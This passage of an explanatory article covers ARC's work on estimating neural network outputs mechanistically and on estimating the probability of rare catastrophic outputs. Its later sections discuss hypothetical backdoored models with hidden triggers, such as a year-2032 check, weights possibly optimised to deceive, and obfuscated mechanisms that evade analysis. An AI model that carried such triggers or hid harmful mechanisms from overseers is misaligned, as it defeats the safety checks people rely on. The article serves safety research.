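ARC conjectures that deduction can always do this well, given suitable advice about the network's structure. ARC calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. It holds that every architecture M has an estimator G, and that for every setting of the weights θ there is some advice π, no longer than a constant times the length of the weights. G takes the weights, the advice, a question c about the network and a tolerance ε. It must meet three conditions:

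1. It takes at most a constant times as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random questions, is no larger than that of sampling.
3. It is mechanistic.

The second condition in symbols is

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

where x is the random input, E_x and E_c are averages over inputs and questions, and Var_x is the variance over inputs.

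Asking random questions prevents the advice from simply stating the network's average output for G to copy. For the networks that return the largest of ten numbers, c could be the last five numbers on the list and x the first five. There are about a billion possible values of c, and advice about as long as the weights is too short to hold a separate answer for each.

G only has to be accurate on average, not on every question. For some architectures, a question could contain an arbitrary computer program for the network to run, and advice that someone wrote before seeing the program couldn't help with it.

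ARC limits the length of the advice partly because it wants to update the advice as quickly as training updates the weights. It also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for a network to have much more structure than its weights could hold.

### Why advice might be enough

The idea behind the principle is that if a simple estimate is wrong by more than chance allows, something in the network's structure must be responsible, and advice can describe it. For example, in the circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" with random inputs, each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives an estimate of 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both. Advice that identifies the shared input corrects the estimate without anyone running the circuit.

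In other cases the discrepancy is just luck. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs but only the first 10 matter, and it happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Sampling takes about 10,000 runs to tell 49% from 50%. The advice only needs to state that the other 90 inputs don't matter. G can then get the exact answer by running the circuit once on each of the 1,024 combinations.

If G has time for only 512 combinations, it treats the rest as coin tosses. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling with 512 runs. Deduction gains little here because there is nothing left to understand, so for networks in general, ARC aims only to match sampling. ARC expects to do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

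### What counts as mechanistic

The principle would be trivial without the third condition, because sampling satisfies the other two. Since "mechanistic" has no formal definition, ARC relies on examples. In one of them, the advice suggests only that a circuit's average output is 0, and G then runs the circuit on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimate would be 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, because the runs establish only those 100 outputs. Even if the circuit always outputs 1, G can't give that estimate without advice that explains why.

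A mechanistic estimator may still use random numbers. To estimate how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, it could factorise some chosen at random, as long as it assumes that half of the rest have an even number. ARC also rules out generalising from samples of a network's parts, even if the samples come from a distribution deduced from the weights.

ARC's researchers believe their opinions about particular cases are firm enough for the condition to guide their work. But without a definition, nobody can prove the principle, and its defenders could answer a counterexample by saying that the wrong estimators had been ruled out.

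### Building the advice during training

The principle is that good advice exists, but that doesn't help if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm whose running time is at most a constant multiple of the training time. The explaining algorithm has access to the same random choices as training and builds up the advice while training builds up the weights. The error is averaged over training runs as well as questions.

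The finished weights may not show how training chose them. Suppose a training algorithm generates many random networks and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from what we would predict from its structure. An explaining algorithm that follows the process can record that the network was selected this way, but there may be no short way to check the record against the weights.

ARC accepts advice that G can't check. If G had to check it, ARC would allow more time, by a factor equal to the length of the weights. A rough calculation supports this factor. Among 2ᵇ random draws from a normal distribution, the most extreme has a squared error about 1.4b times the average, so the squared error on the worst network with b bits of weights can be on the order of b times the average. Squared error usually falls in inverse proportion to computation, so b times as much computation roughly compensates.

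### How cumulant propagation works

ARC's most developed estimator is cumulant propagation, which it introduced in 2022. It applies to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies ReLU to each result. The network's inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The method works out the distribution of values at each layer from the distribution at the layer before, without running the network on any inputs.

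It describes each distribution by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution is from normal, and for a normal distribution they are all 0. The user chooses K, the highest order to track. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. At the input, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
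2. At each matrix of weights, the new cumulants follow exactly from the old ones. For example, the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means.
3. At each ReLU, the method replaces the function with a series of polynomials (a Hermite expansion), chosen to fit best where the values are most likely to fall. It uses the series to calculate the new cumulants and drops the terms that matter least.
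4. At the output, the first-order cumulants are the estimate.

In a small example with K = 2, two neurons receive standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.6. After ReLU, each output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The first two terms of the series for the covariance of the outputs are 0.25 × 0.6 and 0.08 × 0.6². They add up to 0.179, close to the exact covariance of 0.180.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes the first output minus half the second. Its value has a mean of 0.199 and a variance of 0.246. If that value were normally distributed, its mean after ReLU would be 0.314, but the true mean is 0.261. The estimate is 20% too high because a combination of only two such outputs is far from normal. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related values, so the sum is much closer to normal. Tracking third- and fourth-order cumulants corrects part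 of the remaining error.

ARC's algorithm has to calculate terms that repeat a neuron, such as its variance, more carefully than terms that involve different neurons. In a random network of width 256, two different neurons have a typical correlation of about 1/16, so keeping only the first term of the series loses about 2% of their covariance. A neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so the same shortcut loses 27% of its variance. When ARC removed the more careful calculation and a related adjustment, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

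### Results on random networks

For networks of fixed depth, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves that the best version of the algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², where n is the width, compared with n²/ε² for sampling.

For a network of width n, reaching a squared error of ε² = 1/n² by sampling takes n² runs of about n² operations per layer, or about n⁴ in total. Tracking cumulants up to second order gives a squared error of the same order with about n³ operations per layer, mainly from multiplying n × n matrices. At a width of 256, that is about 17 million operations per layer instead of 4.3 billion, before constant factors.

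The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, and errors of order 1/n² or smaller. It also applies only in the limit of large width, so ARC tested the algorithm on ReLU networks of practical size, using 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, they reached the same error with less than 1% as many operations.

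The algorithm's advantage over sampling depends heavily on depth. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants, though the theory predicts that it would do better than sampling again at a greater width. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise its code.

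These results meet the bar, but the estimator works from the weights alone, without advice, because random weights have no structure to describe. Since every network starts out random, ARC compares these results to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would show how to update the estimate as training changes the weights, and ARC expects that to be much harder.

### Half-spaces, logic formulas and permanents

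ARC has tested the principle on other random problems where the quantity to estimate is the average of a product. In one, k random vectors each rule out half of all directions, and the task is to find the share of directions that none of them rules out. If the vectors were unrelated, the answer would be 1/2ᵏ. In another, random 3-SAT, each of k clauses requires at least one of three randomly chosen conditions to hold, and the task is to find the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy every clause. Each clause alone excludes an eighth of the assignments, so if the clauses were independent, the share would be (7/8)ᵏ. But clauses share variables, just as the two brackets shared x₂.

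ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* handles both problems by multiplying in one factor at a time. The exact product would soon become too complicated to work with, so after each multiplication the method keeps a simpler approximation, made of the parts most likely to affect the average once the remaining factors are multiplied in. For half-spaces, the approximation is a low-degree polynomial. The results roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

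Matching sampling can be very hard or require almost no work, depending on the problem, and permanents include examples of both. The permanent of a matrix is a sum with one term for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, and each term is the product of the chosen entries. ARC is further behind sampling when the entries are random zeros and ones. When they are random plus and minus ones, ARC calls the problem trivial, because the terms are uncorrelated. For a 10 × 10 matrix of plus and minus ones, answering 0 every time estimates the average term more accurately than sampling does until the number of samples reaches about 3.6 million, the total number of terms.

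### An open contest

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in its last layer. AIcrowd scores each program by its squared error and reduces that score by up to half if the program uses less than the full compute budget. The rules allow any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

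In the first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. The organisers report that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*).

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), posted on the contest's forum, surveys the methods that contestants published. Several of the best programs replaced random inputs with 66,048 evenly spread directions and skipped neurons that almost never activate. Their squared errors were around 2 × 10⁻⁷. Methods that propagate cumulants levelled off at about 9 × 10⁻⁷, even with more computation. One contestant traced this to errors in the means, which each layer passes on almost unchanged and adds to, so they build up over 32 layers.

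One team improved the cumulant method by replacing the fourth-order cumulants with a compressed version that has at most four components. This cut the error by 48% compared with tracking them in full, and used roughly 1/200 of the computation. The error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread directions. The team's best entry combined the two approaches by running the network on chosen inputs and correcting the result with a deduced estimate for layer 9, which lowered the final error by about 18%.

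The survey covers only part of the field. One contestant found 864 submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all undocumented. Two entries at the top of the public leaderboard had far lower errors than any published method could explain, and their authors published nothing about them. Both disappeared from the board after a final rescoring, without a public explanation.

The evenly spread directions also show why "mechanistic" needs a better definition. As a rough guide, ARC suggests checking whether a method avoids random or pseudorandom sampling. A fixed set of directions passes that check, but the method still runs the network on some inputs and assumes that the others give similar results on average, which ARC's stricter rule forbids. Such a method can beat plain sampling without explaining how the network works. So can quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard way of spreading out samples,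 which did up to 10 times better than plain sampling in ARC's tests. Beating sampling is therefore evidence of understanding only if the estimate is derived from the weights.

For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to give cumulant methods a better chance. In September 2026, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* described a one-person team's program that tracks third-order cumulants. The program stood around tenth on the public leaderboard and used about a quarter of the budget, which suggests that the poor results in the first phase had a lot to do with depth. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, but the leaderboard is provisional because the final ranking depends on running each team's chosen program on new networks.

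The contest has a separate prize for the method that most improves understanding of the problem. For this prize, ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favor mechanistic methods over ones that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants. This preference is sensible because the score alone can't distinguish the two kinds of method.

### What trained networks would require

In a trained network, cumulant propagation may drop the important terms. Training can make a few high-order relations between neurons much stronger than they would be by chance, and an algorithm that tracks only low orders would miss them. ARC hopes to use advice to identify which of these relations to track, updating the advice slightly after each training step.

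ARC's first serious attempt was on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. The advice is a list of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates the network, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside the weights. Getting an estimate from the coefficients requires summing an infinite series. When ARC described the work in 2025, it had only partly worked out how to do this efficiently. On fully trained networks, ARC has matched sampling for the AlgZoo model with 32 weights but not for the one with 432.

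More broadly, ARC hopes to use compression of the weights as advice. It reasons that any structure that misleads an estimator also allows a shorter description of the weights. In an invented example, a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and its weight matrix is the product of a random 1,000 × 100 matrix and a random 100 × 1,000 matrix. Pairs of neurons in this layer have correlations of about 0.1, compared with about 0.03 if the weights were independent, so an estimator designed for independent weights would drop terms that matter. The two smaller matrices contain only 200,000 numbers, compared with the layer's million weights. An estimator that receives them as advice can treat the layer as two random layers in a row, and ARC's methods work best on random layers.

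The general plan is to first build an estimator that works without advice on any network whose weights have no shorter description from which a computer could quickly rebuild them. The next step is to compress a trained network as far as possible and apply the estimator to the compressed version. If this worked, solving the problem for random instances of a flexible enough architecture would be a large step towards solving it for trained networks. ARC has singled out random recurrent networks as a promising case because they reuse the same weights at every step and can in principle carry out any computation.

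ARC doesn't think the plan works exactly as stated. A network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The useful structure could then be in the scrambled numbers, and a compression of the original weights wouldn't reveal it. ARC also doesn't know whether an algorithm could find the compression as fast as training finds the weights.

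Real data raises another problem because the principle assumes a known distribution of inputs, and nobody can deduce from a language model's weights how often people ask it for help with homework. ARC would allow an estimator to learn about the inputs from samples, as long as its account of the model remains mechanistic. In a simple case, where the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from the samples and then deduce the network's average output. This gives a smaller error than averaging the network's outputs on the same samples.

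### How the bar relates to full understanding

ARC generally considers matching random sampling easier than fully understanding a network, although the two standards often coincide. If ARC's principle is right, an estimate that does worse than sampling is good evidence that the explanation it uses leaves out some of the network's structure.

Passing at a single compute budget is much weaker evidence than passing at every budget. For the network that returns the largest of four numbers, the false claim that it sorts its list leads to an estimate of 100%, which is off by only 0.08 percentage points. Sampling needs about 1,250 runs to get that close. The principle requires the estimate to match sampling at every budget, and on random questions as well as the overall average. At 100,000 runs, sampling's typical error is about 0.009 points, so the estimate of 100% fails because its error is about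 nine times as large.

Surprise accounting puts no limit on computation, so a short description could score well even if it took years to turn into a prediction. The sampling bar limits computation strictly but allows the advice to be several times longer than the weights. An explanation could therefore match sampling and still contain far more bits than the optimization that selected the network.

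The practical advantage of the sampling bar is that nobody has to decide how surprising a positive weight or a matching pair of gates is. Nobody has to choose between 90% and 99% either, because the comparison sets the threshold. Someone still has to choose the questions or the set of networks over which to average the error, the type of sampling to compare with, and how to count computation. The contest settled these in its rules, and its organisers changed the shape of the networks between phases when the first choice favoured sampling. But once the rules are fixed, two research groups that test the same estimator will get the same result. Surprise accounting can't yet ensure this for any trained network.

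## What would meeting the bar say about rare or dangerous behaviour?

We would learn very little about rare or dangerous behaviour from an explanation meeting the bar, unless the explanation is about that behaviour. Suppose a language model does something harmful on one input in a million, and its loss on that input is 10 nats higher than an explanation predicts. The behaviour changes the average loss by 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001 nats. If the gap between the baseline's loss and the network's loss is 7 nats, this is about 0.00014% of the gap. An explanation that omits the behaviour and gets everything else right therefore recovers 99.99986% of the loss.

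Counting bits has the same weakness. Suppose someone runs the model on a million inputs and the behaviour never appears. An explanation that rules the behaviour out leaves no surprise about its absence. An explanation that gives it a probability of one in a million on each input leaves log₂(1/0.999999) bits per input, or about 1.44 bits in total. The simple explanation of the largest-number network came to about 240,000 bits, so a difference of 1.44 bits would hardly affect a comparison. If the behaviour had appeared once, that input would have added about 20 bits of surprise to the explanation that allowed it and refuted the one that ruled it out.

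A proof that a network is at least 95.3% accurate still allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million lists, and any of them could be the dangerous one. The sampling bar is also easy to pass when a behaviour is rare. If a behaviour has a probability of one in a million, an estimate from 10,000 random runs has a typical error of about ten in a million. An estimator that always answers 0 is wrong by only one in a million, so it beats sampling. Sampling becomes more accurate only after a million runs, and by then it would probably have found the behaviour anyway. The sampling bar also averages errors over random questions, so an estimator can pass it and still be badly wrong about an unusual question that matters.

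An explanation of typical behaviour sometimes covers rare cases too. The two halves of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) circuit always give opposite outputs, so anyone who found this while explaining why the circuit usually outputs TRUE would also know that it always does. But the measures don't guarantee this. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (ARC, 2024) describes a sparse autoencoder whose loss covers a whole distribution of inputs, including ones too rare to sample. That loss is still an average, so training could ignore a feature for lethality, which might be vital for predicting a catastrophe but almost useless on ordinary inputs. ARC left open which loss would work better.

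Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour happens about 1,000 times. They also note that safety tests usually look for inputs that cause harm and neglect the randomness in a model's outputs, which can occasionally produce a harmful answer to an ordinary prompt.

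The probability of a rare behaviour can also rise sharply after training. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032. It behaves well unless the year is 2032, when it does something completely different. That behaviour might have a negligible probability in every test before 2032 and then a probability near 1 once the year begins.

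### Estimating the probability from structure

ARC's answer is to make the rare event the thing to estimate. It calls the task low probability estimation. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a detector C that outputs 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise, the task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]

for x drawn from D, when the probability is too small for sampling.

To illustrate how structure could help, ARC describes a catastrophe detector that outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each condition has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling until all three conditions hold at once would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about 3 × 10⁶ runs in total.

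Both figures are for very rough estimates, since a million runs will miss a one-in-a-million condition 37% of the time. A precise answer would take hundreds of times as many runs with either method, so the gap between them would still be enormous. The example also samples each condition, which doesn't count as "mechanistic" under ARC's strict definition. ARC expects that understanding the conditions themselves would reduce the number of runs further.

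The saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unusual, and on those inputs each of the three conditions holds 1% of the time, independently of the others. On all other inputs, the conditions never hold. Each condition still has an overall probability of one in a million, but the probability of all three is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is 100 million times higher than the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸.

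In Hilton's example, a tester would have to forge convincing documents from 2032 to trigger the behaviour. With low probability estimation, the tester only needs a distribution that includes some convincing documents, perhaps made by randomising the president's name and other details that nobody can predict. If three neurons each detect one detail, and the harmful behaviour follows when all three are active, an estimator could find this in the weights without a document that activates all three.

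### Tests on small language models

In the first experiments on language models, searching for inputs worked better than analysing the model's internals. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed transformers with one, two and four layers eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings and unrelated English words. The rare event was that a particular token chosen in advance got the highest score as the next token. They picked tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model.

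Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a trigger word appears in one input in a million. If we draw inputs so that it appears in half of them, we count each input that contains it as 10⁻⁶/0.5, or two millionths, instead of 1. The average is still correct, and it takes far fewer runs to estimate. To decide which tokens to make more common, Wu and Hilton used gradients, which measure how the score responds to changes in the input.

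Their main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, applies the presumption of independence. It records the activation just before the output on random inputs and splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which gives over 4 billion artificial activations from 65,000 inputs. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the chosen token. Sorting the parts avoids having to check every pair.

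Both importance sampling methods did better than this decomposition, which did better than naive sampling. Their lead might have been larger with more advanced sampling methods, which the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* mentions but doesn't test. The decomposition is also a weak test of ARC's ideas, because it uses only the last layer's activations and gets them by running the model on samples.

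Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that the ranking of methods depends partly on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton's rule gives an estimate q of a true probability p a loss of

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low therefore has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of 0 has an infinite loss, and importance sampling often gives 0 for the rarest events because it finds no input that causes them. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

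Parulekar and Liu's own method replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. If a tenth of activations pass the first of nine thresholds, and a tenth of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, the probability of passing all nine is 10⁻⁹. At each stage the method keeps the activations that passed, generates similar ones and raises the threshold. When over- and underestimates count about equally, it performs better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two are nearly equal on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, the decomposition can perform better because it tends to overestimate, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to dependence between uncorrelated parts.

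Even when the rare event is the target, someone has to decide how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. At these probabilities, either mistake barely changes the squared error that the sampling bar uses.

ARC continues to work on estimates from structure because a search can fail completely. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody has a practical way to find an input with a given hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as 0. Treating the hash as random immediately gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

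### Results on random networks

By 2026 ARC had a method that worked without examples of the event, though only on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* tests this method, cumulant propagation, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input is above 3.

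The method estimates this probability from the shape of the distribution, so it doesn't need an example of the event. If a neuron's input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7, it exceeds 3 about once in 110,000 inputs. With a standard deviation of 0.6, it does so about once in 3.5 million. Small errors in the shape therefore cause large errors in the probability, so the tail is harder to estimate accurately than the average.

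*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* gave the method about as much compute as N = 5,695 ordinary runs. With that much compute, sampling does worse than guessing 0 when the probability being estimated is below 1/N. The method's relative error was under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about 1 in 570,000, though according to ARC's summary it achieves this only "sometimes". It still beat every other method tested down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

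This is much better evidence for ARC's approach than the language model experiments are, but a random network has no hidden trigger. Its rare outputs come from the tail of the same distribution as its common ones. A model that checks for 2032 has a specific mechanism learned in training, and a method that tracks only low-order cumulants could miss it.

ARC would eventually like to train models to lower the estimate. Ordinary training may never sample a rare, very harmful event, so the model never learns to avoid it. Training on an estimate of the loss could teach the model to avoid the event even if it never happens. In a first trial, ARC used its estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

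### Regularities in real data

A model's weights don't contain every fact about the inputs it will receive. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. Each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the three frequencies gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹², but this assumes the properties are independent, and people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. That correlation would come from how people behave, so it can't be deduced from the weights unless the model has learned it.

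ARC replies that an explanation needs to include such a correlation only if the model's weights encode it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it removes much of the practical value, since the weights usually don't encode how often some odd prompt will make the model misbehave. Matolcsi also spent a year at ARC without learning exactly what it means for an explanation to contain as much knowledge as the model.

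A more practical answer is ARC's rule that an estimator may learn about the data from samples, but not about the model. ARC argues in its 2026 overview that training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to deceive them, whereas nothing has optimised the data this way. This seems right for ordinary prompts, though less so for prompts from people trying to break the model. The rule also helps only with correlations common enough to appear in the data. However, collecting prompts takes far fewer resources than running a large model and a slow detector on each of them, so researchers could look for correlations in far more prompts than they could test.

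Letting another neural network generate the inputs formally avoids the problem, because the probability becomes a purely mathematical quantity. But that network has to learn from real data, so the same regularities reappear inside it. In the discussion of Matolcsi's criticisms, an ARC researcher conceded that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the problem. The researcher still preferred to work out explanations for purely mathematical tasks first, expecting this to make the problem of real data more concrete.

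More fundamentally, Matolcsi doubts whether anyone could estimate such probabilities for a real chatbot. One example is the probability that a prompt of ten random words produces a reply of at least 100 words that ends with a threat to kill the user. This is hard to estimate because a story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways.

ARC doesn't think it needs precise answers to questions like this. It thinks catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take by accident, so a model that sometimes chooses them deliberately will take them at a much higher rate than a harmless one. If the two rates were 10⁻¹² and 10⁻³⁰, for example, we could still tell the models apart using an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a million. This is a good reply if the aim is to detect deception, but it doesn't help someone who has to show that a particular risk is below one in a billion.

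### Structure that nobody can find afterwards

Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, no efficient analysis can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. ARC worries that a network's weights could hide a harmful mechanism in a similar way. The original mechanism and the procedure that scrambled it could then form a short explanation, but there might be no practical way to recover it from the finished weights. In that case, sampling and analysis could both miss a rare trigger.

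This is why ARC plans to build its advice during training, recording each piece of structure as training adds it. ARC accepts that this might take as much compute as training itself, and thinks doubling the compute would be well worth it to avoid catastrophe. The argument concerns the worst case, and ordinary training may never produce a mechanism that is so well hidden. But the plan requires access from the start of training, so it would not help with a finished model whose training nobody recorded, or with weights in which someone deliberately hid a mechanism.

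A trigger can also defeat the method when its mechanism is clearly visible. In an old example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Testers can't put the factors in a prompt, because they don't know them. If they try random primes of the right size, the chance of picking a correct one is about 1 in 10³⁰⁵. Even a perfect estimate of the danger would therefore be tiny, and Matolcsi argues that training against it would have no effect.

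ARC hopes to describe such inputs without producing them. An estimator might accept "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048" as a distribution, even though nobody can sample from it. The probability of harm on that distribution would be close to 1. In 2025, Matolcsi knew of no worked-out proposal for this. A person or an automated search would also have to identify factorisation as a possible trigger.

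### Explanations that people can't read

None of the bars requires an explanation that a person can understand. An explanation that only an algorithm can read may be enough for training, since an optimiser needs only a number to reduce. But training could lower the estimated probability without lowering the true one, by pushing the model towards behaviour that the estimator handles badly. A person who could read the explanation might notice this.

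Readability matters more when someone has to decide whether to release a model. An explanation such as "the model checks whether the year is 2032" shows engineers what to remove and what else to test, unlike an estimate of 10⁻¹² with a billion numbers of supporting advice. At Hilton's talk, someone asked whether the real goal was to find the 2032 feature or to calculate its probability. Hilton answered that the algorithm would work by finding such structure, so the same algorithm may achieve both goals, but only if someone can put what it finds into words.

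People also have to judge what counts as harm. The estimate covers only outputs that the detector flags, and a model more capable than its detector might produce catastrophic outputs that look harmless. ARC hopes to catch such outputs by flagging those that look good for unusual reasons, but its 2026 overview says nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

Without a readable explanation, people would have to trust the estimator's record on events common enough to check. Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4 billion times on each kind of text to measure probabilities down to one in a billion. Checking an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ this way would take about a billion times as many runs.
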